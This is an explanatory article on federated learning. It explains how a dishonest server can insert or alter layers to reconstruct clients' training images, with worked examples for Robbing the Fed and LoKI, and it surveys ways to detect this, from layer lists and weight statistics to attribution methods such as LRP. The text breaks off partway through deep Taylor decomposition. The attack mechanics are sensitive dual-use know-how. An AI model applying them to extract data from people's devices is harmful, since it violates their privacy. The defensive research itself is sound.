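# Locating suspicious layers in a neural network with attribution methods, and how far the results can be trusted

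## Leaking layers, tampered layers and attribution scores

Attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network, or each part of its input, contributes to the network's output. Researchers developed them mainly to explain predictions, such as by showing which pixels of a photograph led a classifier to answer "cat". A smaller body of work uses the same scores for security, to find a layer or a group of parameters that leaks private data or that somebody has tampered with. *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes* (Nandi, Batista and colleagues, 2025) describes the central example, DRArmor, a tool for people who take part in shared training. It searches the model they receive for layers that a dishonest server has added to copy their data.

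### Layers, gradients and federated learning

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the whole incoming list, multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, its bias. Many networks then apply the ReLU rule, which replaces negative results with zero. A neuron is called active for an input if its result is above zero. Convolutional layers, common in image models, instead slide small grids of weights (kernels) across the image. The weights and biases are the model's parameters.

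The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on an example, and a parameter's gradient is how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, usually using the average gradient over a batch of examples.

Federated learning divides this work among many parties. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, trace it to around 2016 and quote the usual definition, in which clients solve a machine learning problem together under a central server, keep their raw data and send only focused updates. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round, in which the server sends the current model to selected clients and each client trains it on local data. Under FedSGD, the client returns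 a gradient. Under FedAvg, which needs less communication, the client takes several training steps before returning its updated parameters. The server averages what the clients return and starts the next round.

Federated learning is attractive in medicine because, even when many patients have a given disease, their records sit in separate health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). Hospitals have used it to train models, banks have used it to build fraud detectors, and Google and Apple have used it on phones, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The same paper describes Google's move to a new system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to secure server hardware that can decrypt it only for programs that outsiders can inspect. The attacks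 below concern the older and still common arrangement, in which the client trains a model that the server supplies.

That arrangement protects privacy only if the updates reveal little about the data. An honest-but-curious server follows the rules but studies the updates it receives. A malicious server also alters the model before sending it out. Either server may try to recover a client's training data from its updates, which is called a data reconstruction attack. A common protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates.

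### What an attribution score measures

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words. Data attribution scores training examples. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model, from single neurons to whole layers, and matters most for finding a bad layer.

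The techniques are much the same in all three cases. Researchers can remove or alter a part and watch the output, compute gradients, or fit a simple linear model that imitates the network near one input. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 8.0 on one picture, and switching off a neuron lowers the score to 7.5. A crude attribution score for that neuron on that picture is 0.5. On another picture it may well be zero. An attribution score always belongs to a particular output and usually to a particular input, so the results of a search for bad components depend on which inputs the searcher tries.

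The standard way for a client to protect its whole update is to add random noise to every gradient before sending it, but enough noise to hide the data also makes the model worse. Nandi and colleagues argue that a client who knows which layer leaks can protect only that layer, though this helps only if the client has found the right one.

### How a layer gives away its input

Take one neuron in a fully connected layer, with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and bias b. Before the ReLU step it computes

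z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to z, meaning how much the loss changes when z changes slightly. If w₁ grows by a tiny amount, z grows by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient of w₁ is c·x₁. Likewise, the gradient of w₂ is c·x₂. When the bias changes, z changes by the same amount, so the bias gradient is c. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient cancels c and leaves x₁ and x₂, the private input.

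Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.7), the neuron is active, and the loss derivative c is 0.5. The weight gradient is 0.5 × (0.2, 0.7) = (0.1, 0.35), and the bias gradient is 0.5. The client sends both as part of an ordinary update. The server divides (0.1, 0.35) by 0.5 and gets exactly (0.2, 0.7), without knowing the label or guessing what the picture looks like. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the server can recover all of them from a single neuron with 3,072 weights. The only condition is that c is not zero.

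This no longer works when several samples in a batch activate the same neuron. For example, a second sample, (0.6, 0.1), might activate it with a loss derivative of 0.3, giving a weight gradient of (0.18, 0.03). The client reports only the summed gradients, which are (0.28, 0.38) for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. Averaging would halve both and leave their ratio unchanged. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.35, 0.475), which matches neither sample. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. The server recovers a weighted combination of the inputs, in which each input's weight is its loss derivative divided by the sum of all the loss derivatives. Here the weights are 5/8 and 3/8. With two photographs the result resembles a double exposure, and with several dozen it is usually useless.

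However, samples that don't activate the neuron drop out of the sum, because ReLU sets their loss derivative to zero. If only one sample in the batch activates a neuron, that neuron still gives a perfect copy of the sample. The attacker therefore needs neurons that only one sample activates.

### Robbing the Fed and LoKI

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, solved it by inserting a small block called an imprint module into the model. The neurons in its first layer all have the same weights, so they all measure the same quantity, such as the average brightness of the picture. Each neuron has a different bias, which sets a cut-off, and the neuron is active only for pictures brighter than that cut-off. The server spaces the cut-offs so that it expects equal shares of the pictures to fall between neighbouring ones, which requires a rough idea of how brightness varies in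 the clients' data.

The two samples above show how this undoes the mixing. Their average brightness is 0.45 for (0.2, 0.7) and 0.35 for (0.6, 0.1). Suppose neuron A has a cut-off of 0.3 and neuron B a cut-off of 0.4. Both samples activate A, so its gradients are the mixture, (0.28, 0.38) for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. Only the brighter sample activates B, whose gradients are (0.1, 0.35) and 0.5. Dividing B's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the brighter sample, (0.2, 0.7). Subtracting B's gradients from A's leaves (0.18, 0.03) and 0.3, and the same division gives the other sample, (0.6, 0.1). The subtraction works only if a sample produces the same loss derivative at both neurons. The server ensures this by giving all the neurons identical connections to the next layer (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *LOKI*).

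Recovery fails when two pictures fall between the same pair of cut-offs, so more neurons mean more recovered pictures. Fowl and colleagues calculate that 156 cut-offs are enough to recover over half of a batch of 64 perfectly, on average. They put a module with 128 cut-offs in front of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and recovered most of a batch of 64 photographs almost exactly. A variant targets a single victim with one very narrow brightness range, and the attacker waits for a batch in which exactly one picture falls inside it. This variant extracted one photograph, accurate to machine precision, from an update averaged over 16,384 photographs, and its module added about 1% to the model's parameters.

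Robbing the Fed works poorly with FedAvg once secure aggregation combines many clients. LoKI, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, targets that setting. With 100 clients holding 64 pictures each, 6,400 pictures share the same cut-offs. LoKI adds a convolutional layer in front of two fully connected ones and sends each client different kernels. For a colour picture, three kernels copy the red, green and blue channels forward unchanged, and the client's other kernels output zero. One client's pictures come out on channels 1 to 3, the next client's on channels 4 to 6, and so on. A weight's gradient is the loss derivative times its input, so it is zero when the input is zero. Each client's pictures therefore keep their own positions when secure aggregation adds up the updates, and the server can read them off separately and tell which client each came from.

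The bias gradients do get mixed, since a neuron has only one bias, but Zhao and colleagues found that the server can recover the picture without them. The separated weight gradient is already the picture up to a scale factor, so the server rescales it to make the largest value 1. If the largest value in the original picture was lower than 1, the copy comes out somewhat too bright.

Zhao and colleagues report that LoKI leaks 76 to 86% of all training samples in a single round. In the main experiment, with 100 clients under FedAvg and secure aggregation, it recovered 5,290 of 6,400 pictures from the CIFAR-100 dataset (82.66%), 5,202 from Tiny ImageNet (81.28%) and 4,907 handwritten digits from MNIST (76.67%). A version of Robbing the Fed that they adapted to the same conditions recovered 50 or fewer from each. They counted a picture only if no other picture had activated its neuron and the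 copy scored above 0.5 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. These rates depend on the server setting the cut-offs well. With completely random cut-offs, the rate on CIFAR-100 can fall by more than 20%, although a server can improve its choice from round to round.

Both groups expected their modules to be hard to spot. Fowl and colleagues note that the server can shuffle the cut-offs, mix in ordinary neurons that help with the task, and leave the layer dormant until the attack. Zhao and colleagues add that the module can sit deeper in the network if the earlier layers pass the picture along, and that phones may lack the computing power for a thorough check. Because of this difficulty, Nandi and colleagues examined what a layer contributes to the output. Carletti and colleagues disagree that the modules are hard to spot, because participants normally agree on the architecture beforehand,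 and a client that knows which layers to expect will notice extra ones.

### Leaks that need no extra layer

The division trick recovers the input to the fully connected layer. In a convolutional network, such layers come late, after earlier layers have heavily processed the picture. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason earlier attackers had to insert a layer at the front. In the *ARES* attack, the server changes only weights and biases, not the architecture. It recovers the processed values that enter an existing fully connected layer, then searches for the simplest picture consistent with them.

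An attacker may not even need to alter the weights. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes the trade-off attackers have usually faced. Manipulating the model extracts more data, but clients who inspect the model may expose the manipulation. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) weakened that trade-off considerably in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. In their attack, the server only observes. It finds a sample that is the only one activating some neuron, recovers it by division, and subtracts its share from all the other gradients. This leaves other samples as the only ones at their neurons, so the server can repeat the process. From a network trained without tampering, they recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The method requires the network's first layer to be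 fully connected and clients to use FedSGD.

This limits what any search for inserted layers can achieve. In the network that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked, the first layer leaks nearly everything even though nobody has tampered with it. A check that flagged this layer would correctly locate the leak but wrongly suggest that the server had tampered with it. The client would still lose the data if the check correctly passed the whole model as untampered.

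### Three different targets

People looking for "the bad part" of a model may mean any of three things, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

DRArmor targets layers that a server inserts on purpose. An inserted layer need not contain anybody's data when it arrives, because the damage happens during training, through the update. The client can in principle compare the model with a trusted reference, such as the agreed list of layers.

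A model can store pieces of its training data in its parameters during ordinary training, without any attacker, and people who later obtain or query the model may be able to extract them. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review mentions the instructions that users type into large language models, which can contain sensitive information that a model then memorises. There is no clean copy of the model to compare against, because the same training run produced both the useful knowledge and the stored secrets. The parameters that hold a secret may also be used for the model's ordinary tasks.

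A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly until somebody puts a certain sticker on one. The harm is a wrong output rather than a leak. The components responsible may contribute almost nothing on normal pictures and a lot on triggered ones, so the choice of test input matters more than it does for an inserted layer. Nandi and colleagues sometimes call the layers that LoKI inserts "back-door layers", but these have no such trigger.

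### The hypothesis behind the search

DRArmor assumes that a layer built to copy data depends strongly on the input but contributes little to the task. Nandi and colleagues reason that if the task is to recognise cats, a layer that reproduces the photograph has no particular part in producing the answer "cat". Such a layer should have a large gradient and low relevance. Relevance is an attribution score computed by tracing the output back through the network. DRArmor computes both for every layer and flags those whose gradient is large compared with their relevance.

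The mathematics of the leak gives this some support. The loss derivative c cancels in the division, so an attacker can make a layer's influence on the output very small and still recover the input exactly. The influence cannot be zero, because both gradients would then be zero and the division would be undefined. In practice, it also cannot be arbitrarily small. Zhao and colleagues found that under FedAvg, rounding erases an update that is tiny compared with the weights, so the images cannot be recovered.

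The module's position counts against the hypothesis. LoKI inserts its layers at the front of the model, so all information about the photograph passes through them to reach the later layers. A layer on the only route from input to output seems unlikely to contribute little to that output, whatever its purpose. Low relevance is more plausible for a module on a side branch, and Fowl and colleagues mention a version that only adds the sum of its outputs to the next layer.

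Strong dependence on the input is not guaranteed either. A neuron that measures the average brightness of a 3,072-number picture has weights of 1/3,072 each. Its output changes by at most about 0.018 when the picture changes by a distance of 1, a weak response. The version for FedAvg divides those weights by the gap between neighbouring cut-offs. With 256 cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the response becomes 256 times larger, about 4.6. Two layers with the same purpose can therefore look very different on this measure. Whether either stands out also depends on the other layers in the model, so the hypothesis needs to be tested by experiment.

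### Counting the errors

In such an experiment, researchers plant bad layers in a model, run the check and count how many planted and harmless layers it flags. For example, a model might have 3 planted layers and 20 harmless ones, and the check might flag 2 of the planted layers and 4 of the harmless ones.

The true positive rate is the share of bad layers that the check flags, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless layers that it flags, 4 out of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged layers that are bad, 2 out of 6, or 33%. The client in this example sees only the six flags, and four of them are wrong even though the false positive rate is 20%. If the client removes all six layers, the model loses four that it needed, and one inserted layer continues to leak.

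## Checks to run before attribution

Without computing any attribution scores, a client can compare a received model's layers with the ones it expects, look for odd patterns in the weights, and watch how the model behaves on the client's own data. Most of these checks take little compute, and some give more certain results than attribution. How much they reveal depends on what the client knew before the model arrived. Differences in that prior knowledge also explain most of a disagreement over whether inserted layers are hard to find.

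### Comparing the layers with the agreed list

A server can send a model's architecture and its parameters separately. The architecture is the list of layers, with their sizes and connections, and developers usually write it as program code. If every client already has that code, the server only needs to send the parameter values.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that an inserted layer fails by itself when the client loads the server's numbers into its own copy of the model. The standard loading functions in the deep learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow match the incoming numbers to the layers in that copy. When numbers arrive for a layer that the copy lacks, the software either stops with an error or silently ignores them. In both cases the client never trains the inserted layer, even if it has taken no precautions. The error is more useful, because a client whose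 software ignores the extra numbers never learns that the server tried to insert a layer.

If the server also sends the architecture, the client can make the comparison itself. An imprint module with 128 cut-offs, built for 32 by 32 colour pictures, begins with a fully connected layer of 3,072 × 128 = 393,216 weights. A standard ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, at the end, so another at the front is easy to spot. Carletti and colleagues name the same two signs: an unexpected number of parameters, and fully connected layers where ordinary networks have none.

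A client that has a trusted list of layers should first compare it with the layers the server uses. This comparison needs no threshold or test pictures, and it raises a false alarm only if the two versions differ for an innocent reason, such as a software update. However, it cannot detect a server that keeps the agreed layers but changes the numbers inside them.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

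Carletti and colleagues divide such changes into handcrafted and learned attacks. In a handcrafted attack, the server sets weights by a fixed rule, which tends to leave visible patterns. In a learned attack, it trains the weights until the clients' gradients become easy to decode.

Some attacks, such as LoKI, set convolutional kernels to copy their input. Wang and Li describe a quick test for this, which divides the largest weight in a kernel by the sum of all its other weights, ignoring signs. In a 3 by 3 kernel with nine weights of equal size, the result is 1/8. In a copying kernel, the centre weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the result is infinite.

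Imprint layers are just as visible. When Wang and Li ran Robbing the Fed on ResNet-18 and plotted the imprint layer's parameters, the plot showed identical weights and steadily falling biases, with only the first bias out of order.

Carletti and colleagues turned observations of this kind into four scores, which the client computes for every fully connected layer before training. The table shows the scores for an imprint layer with four inputs and four neurons. All its weights are 1/4, and its biases are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2.

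| Score | What the client computes | Suspicious value | Tiny imprint layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron diversity | Average distance between the weights of two neurons | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Weight entropy | How widely the weights spread over a set of bins | Below 3 bits | 0 |
| Rank ratio | Number of independent neurons, divided by the most the layer could have | Below 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Bias order | Whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced | Either | Both |

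The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of weights in bin i. It is 0 if all the weights fall into one bin and 3 if they spread evenly over eight. The rank ratio counts a neuron as independent if no combination of the other counted neurons can reproduce its weights. The client rejects the model if any of the four scores is suspicious in any layer. The reasoning is that training normally pushes neurons to learn different things, so a layer of identical or proportional neurons is very unlikely to arise by itself.

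Each score can detect some problems that the others miss. In one of the attacks that Carletti and colleagues examined, every second neuron's weights are a copy of its neighbour's, multiplied by a negative number. The two sets of weights can be far apart, so the diversity score is normal even though only half of the neurons are independent.

A careful attacker could still get past these checks. Shuffling the cut-offs, as Fowl and colleagues suggested, defeats the test for sorted biases, and so would a single out-of-place bias like the one in Wang and Li's plot. Mixing in ordinary neurons raises diversity and entropy, because both are measured over the whole layer. If the attacker hides 128 identical neurons among 512 ordinary ones, up to 513 of the layer's 640 neurons are independent, a ratio of 0.802, which just passes. A client could detect the hidden neurons by searching for pairs with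 proportional weights. Carletti and colleagues did not test this kind of disguise.

### Comparing losses and gradients with the previous model

A learned attack leaves no such pattern, because its weights come from an ordinary training procedure with a different goal. But a model trained to produce revealing gradients is usually worse at its official task, and the client can measure this on its own data. When Carletti and colleagues simulated two learned attacks at round 150 of a training run, the model's accuracy on the victim's 64 pictures collapsed.

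Their loss check requires the client to keep the model it trained in its most recent round. The client computes the loss of every local example under the old model and the new one, and looks for four signs:

- The largest loss is above 10 and more than ten times the old largest loss.
- More than 10% of the examples have a loss above the old average plus three standard deviations.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
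- The standard deviation divided by the average has grown by a factor of more than 1.5.

The client rejects the model if at least two signs are present. Suppose the client has 64 pictures, and their losses under the old model averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cut-off for the second sign is then 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0, and seven pictures with losses above 1.0 are enough for that sign. If the 95th percentile of the losses has also risen from 0.7 to 2.5, the client has two signs, so it rejects the model and stops.

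A further check compares the sizes of the gradients that individual examples produce, because one type of learned attack makes them unusually small and uniform. The client checks whether their average size has fallen by more than half, whether their standard deviation has fallen by more than 20%, and whether the average has fallen below a tenth of its old value. Any two of these conditions trigger the alarm, and the third is enough by itself because it also satisfies the first. DRArmor looks for unusually large gradients, so a client relying only on DRArmor's hypothesis could miss this type of attack.

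Carletti and colleagues tested all three checks together, using the original published code for two handcrafted and two learned attacks. They simulated 10 or 100 clients, targeted a fifth of them, and ran 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients, ten times each. With the standard thresholds, the checks detected every attack in every combination.

The false positive rate varied much more. Because the checks judge a whole model, not single layers, this rate is the share of honest rounds that a client rejects. It was below 1% in 19 of the 22 combinations. In the other three, all with ten clients, it was 7.3%, 24.3% and 33.9%. The two highest rates came mainly from the loss check. More cautious thresholds lowered them to 3.7% and 4.1%, and the checks still caught nearly all attacks. The main experiments gave each client a different mix of classes. When the researchers repeated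 the tests for the learned attacks with the classes spread evenly, one combination had a false positive rate of 22.8%.

These false-positive rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. If a client takes part in 200 rounds and one is an attack, a rate of 33.9% means rejecting about 67 honest rounds along with the attack. At 4.1% the client would reject about eight honest rounds, and at 0.1% most likely none. The cautious thresholds look like the better starting point because they reduced detection very little in the setting where Carletti and colleagues compared them.

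Clients on phones often sit out many rounds, so their stored model may be out of date, and an honest new model may look very different from it. Carletti and colleagues therefore repeated the learned attacks on the Tiny ImageNet dataset with only 30% of clients taking part in each round. They report an area under the curve of at least 0.989, meaning that a check had at least a 98.9% chance of rating a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest round. A client joining for the first time has no earlier model to compare with, so they suggest using a randomly initialised model or a public pre-trained one.

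On a data-centre GPU, computing the weight scores took 0.16 seconds for ResNet-18 and 2.1 seconds for a smaller network with large fully connected layers. The loss check took 1.4 to 13.8 seconds and the gradient check 10.5 to 18.9 seconds, depending on the network. A phone would need much longer. Carletti and colleagues have published their code, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2026.

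None of the four attacks was designed to evade these checks. Carletti and colleagues expect that future attackers will have to keep the architecture unchanged and the model's behavior consistent with the previous round. Doing both is hard, but the perfect detection rates do not show that it is impossible.

### Other checks that watch behaviour

The checks a client can run depend on its access to the model. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, Gomes, Mendes and Vilela studied a server that alters neurons to learn a private attribute, such as the gender of a person in a photograph. They propose that clients that can read the weights check for abnormal changes in their distribution, and that clients that can only run the model monitor its accuracy or a similar performance measure. They report detection rates of up to 100% on both datasets.

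Some manipulation leaves the weights looking normal. *Poison to Detect*, by El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, describes a server that gives its victim a model averaged only from the victim's own updates, or those of a few targeted clients, while everyone else gets the honest average. Over several rounds, the victim's model memorises the victim's data. Comparing it with the previous model doesn't reliably reveal this, because the distance between successive models varies anyway if the server uses an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts its step sizes from past gradients.

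In their solution, the client gives some examples of the rarest class in its data a wrong label, then trains as usual. Honest averaging should dilute the error, because no other client has learned it. If the client's own model reproduces 90% of the wrong labels and the next global model only 10%, the difference of 80 percentage points suggests honest averaging. If the global model still reproduces 85%, the server has probably favoured this client's update. One variant uses a small visual trigger instead, and another uses a fingerprint in the weights or gradients. When the server targeted a single client, the three methods detected it within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate, and would be 0.7 if, for example, both were 70%. This result is much weaker than that of Carletti and colleagues, but the attack is harder to detect.

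### Checks that need no earlier model

Wang and Li designed a test for clients that accept whatever architecture they receive. Before normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 randomly chosen local examples. After each step it records the average, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the parameters in a few vulnerable layers, such as the first convolutional layer and the first and last fully connected ones. For batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using statistics of the whole batch, it records the outputs instead. It then computes a Z-score for each measurement:

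Z = (current value − average of earlier values) / standard deviation of earlier values.

If any Z-score passes a threshold, the client skips the round. The whole test took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a high-end desktop GPU.

The threshold is hard to choose. During ordinary training of an untampered ResNet-18, Z-scores reached almost 4,000. One reason may be that each score is based on only a handful of earlier steps. If the earlier values are 0.50000, 0.50001 and 0.50002, their standard deviation is about 0.000008, and a new value of 0.51 gets a Z-score of about 1,200 even though it is only 2% higher.

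Wang and Li compare this with a model whose last layer an attacker had altered. Some of its bias scores reached 97.5 billion, and any sensible threshold would be low enough to catch them. The highest scores they list for the standard deviation of its weights were about 2,160, well within the untampered model's range. The test is fast, but they give detailed results for only this attack and report no true or false positive rates, so its accuracy is largely unknown.

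Another measure that needs only the current model is the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR, which the developers of a learned attack introduced in 2024. The client computes the size of each example's gradient in a layer and divides the largest by the sum of the others:

D-SNR = largest gradient size / sum of the other gradient sizes.

The final score is the highest value in any fully connected or convolutional layer. Four examples with gradients of size 1 give a value of 1/3, while sizes of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 3. A value above 1 means that one example outweighs all the others together, so the summed gradient may reveal that example. With a batch of two examples, the score is always at least 1, so the measure makes sense only for larger batches.

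D-SNR works well against attacks that single out one example. In the attack on the last layer, Wang and Li saw it jump from 0.0271 to infinity, but when they ran Robbing the Fed, it stayed close to 0 in every layer they monitored. That attack's imprint layer recovers many pictures at once, and none of them has to dominate. If 64 pictures produce gradients of equal size, the D-SNR is 1/63, or about 0.016, although the server may be able to read most of them. The server separates the pictures using the difference between neighbouring neurons, which is lost when D-SNR adds up each picture's gradient over the whole layer. Wang and Li also suggest that the measure may not have covered the inserted layer. A low D-SNR is therefore not evidence that a model has no imprint layers.

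### When the client has no reference

Nandi and colleagues built DRArmor because they consider inserted layers hard to spot, whereas Wang and Li call them conspicuous and class them as "rookie moves". Both views can be right, because they assume different clients. Wang and Li's argument about strict loading, like Carletti and colleagues' objection, works only if the client already knows the architecture. Nandi and colleagues assume that any device can receive any model, so their client has no list of expected layers to check the model against.

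*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a system in which the server sends each device a plan containing the TensorFlow graph, a full description of the computation. A device that runs whatever graph it receives has no separate copy of the architecture, so strict loading cannot protect it.

A client's reference may also be useless. If the server's operator designed the architecture, the agreed list may have included a dormant leaking layer from the start, in which case the comparison shows no mismatch. In other projects, the server may have good reasons to send different architectures to different clients or to change them between rounds, so the client can't tell an experiment from an attack.

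Even then, the client can inspect the weights without a reference. LoKI, the attack that Nandi and colleagues used to test DRArmor, should be easy to spot this way. Its copying kernels would give an infinite ratio in the kernel test, and the identical weights in its first fully connected layer would give a rank ratio close to zero. Nandi and colleagues compared DRArmor with defences that add noise to gradients or prune them, but not with a layer list or a weight check, so their experiments don't show that attribution finds inserted layers that these simpler checks would miss.

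Attribution could still help in two situations. In the first, a client has no trusted list and faces a layer disguised well enough to pass the weight checks. In the second, a client needs to locate the leaking layer so that it can keep training and protect only that layer. The loss check flags the model as a whole, which is enough only if the client is willing to skip the round. DRArmor's tests used undisguised LoKI layers, so its performance in the first situation is unknown.

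## Computing an attribution score for each layer

To find a leaking layer by attribution, a client needs one score per layer, measuring its contribution to the output. DRArmor computes this score with two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). Researchers developed both to score individual pixels and neurons. Adding up these scores within each layer doesn't help tell the layers of a simple network apart, because every layer has the same total.

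### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. The client first runs the network forwards and takes the score of one class as the total relevance. It then works backwards, one layer at a time, and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

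Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times its weight in neuron j, zⱼ is the total input to neuron j including its bias, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j.

An example network has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁ = 1. Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is 2h₁ − h₂ = 5.

The output starts with a relevance of 5. Neuron h₁ contributed 6 to the output and h₂ contributed −1, so h₁ receives 6/5 × 5 = 6 and h₂ receives −1/5 × 5 = −1. Negative relevance means the neuron lowered the score.

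The same rule divides the hidden relevance among the inputs. Of the 3 that h₁ received, 1 came from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. Neuron h₂ received −1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, which add up to 1. Its relevance of −1 therefore splits into (−1/1) × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and (2/1) × (−1) = −2 for x₂. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 2 + 1 = 3 and x₂ has a relevance of 4 − 2 = 2.

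The hidden relevances (6, −1) and the input relevances (3, 2) each add up to the output, 5. Bach and colleagues made this conservation of relevance the defining constraint of LRP. Conservation alone does not make a score meaningful, because a method could give every pixel an equal share, or give everything to the first pixel, and still conserve relevance (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*).

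The client must also choose which class score to explain. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, normally start from the score of the predicted class, and suggest the true label as an alternative when the prediction is wrong. The two choices can give quite different results in the early rounds of federated learning, when the model is often wrong.

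The basic rule becomes unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 100 and −99.9, which add up to 0.1. The rule gives the two inputs relevances of 1,000 and −999. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small stabilising term, ε, that moves the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive 500 and −499.5. These add up to 0.5, so the stabilising term has absorbed half of the neuron's relevance. Nandi and colleagues start from this version of LRP and modify it in DRArmor.

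### Every layer in a chain has the same total

In a plain chain of layers without biases, the basic rule passes on all the relevance at every step, so each layer's total relevance equals the output. If a server inserts another layer into the small network above and the output remains 5, the new layer's total is also 5, however little the layer does for the task.

This is a problem for DRArmor's hypothesis because LoKI's layers lie on the only route through the model. If inserted and ordinary layers in a plain chain score differently, the difference must come from how the client combines neuron scores into a layer score.

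A layer's average attribution per neuron mostly reflects its width. A total attribution of 5 gives an average of 0.5 in a layer with 10 neurons and 0.001 in a layer with 5,000. A wide inserted layer would therefore look irrelevant, but so would a harmless layer of the same width.

The absolute values of the relevances add up to 7 for the hidden layer in the example and 5 for the inputs. This sum measures how much the positive and negative relevances in a layer offset each other. A layer can also be scored by the square root of the sum of squared relevances, which depends on how evenly the relevance is spread across neurons. If the relevances total 5, the score is 5 when one neuron has all of it and 0.5 when 100 neurons share it equally.

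Any of these measures might still separate inserted layers from ordinary ones, because a layer of near-identical neurons may well spread relevance unusually. But an unusual spread is different from a low contribution to the task, which relevance was meant to detect.

### What biases and skip connections change

Most real networks have biases, which change how much relevance reaches the layer below. In Bach and colleagues' formula, the inputs of neuron j together receive Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), where bⱼ is the bias. If the neuron is active, a positive bias keeps some relevance from reaching the layer below, and a negative bias adds some.

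The effect can be large in an imprint layer, whose neurons use negative biases as cut-offs. If a picture has an average brightness of 0.45 and a neuron has a cut-off of 0.4, the neuron's value is 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05. The factor is then 1 + 0.4/0.05 = 9, so the pixels receive nine times the neuron's relevance. With a cut-off of 0.3, the factor is 3.

A client could look for such jumps between one layer's total and the next, but an ordinary neuron whose bias nearly cancels its input produces the same jump. Errors can also build up over many layers. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), relevances in the lower layers of very deep models can grow until they reach the limits of the computer's number format.

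Skip connections matter more for finding a bad layer. In a residual network such as ResNet-18, a skip connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output. Relevance can then pass through the block or around it, so the total relevance within the block can be much smaller than the network's output.

How much smaller depends on the rule for dividing relevance where the routes meet. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) describes two such rules. Suppose the skip connection carries a value of 8, the block adds 2, and the sum has a relevance of 5. An equal split gives each route 2.5. A split proportional to the values gives the skip connection 4 and the block 1. An equal split would give half the relevance to an inserted side branch that adds almost nothing, so a client looking for irrelevant branches needs the proportional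 split.

In the backward pass, the two routes meet at the block's input, where the usual procedure adds their relevances, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that adding them can create artefacts if the method computed them separately and on different scales, so it rescales the relevances first.

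An inserted side branch can thus get the low relevance that DRArmor's hypothesis requires. But a harmless residual block can also get low relevance, because it may make only a small correction to what the skip connection carries.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP leaves the choice of rule open. Montavon and colleagues developed DTD to derive rules from a standard approximation in calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function f by a straight line around a reference point x̃:

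f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If f is zero at the reference point, the sum accounts for the whole output, apart from the approximation error. Each term is then the relevance of one input:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

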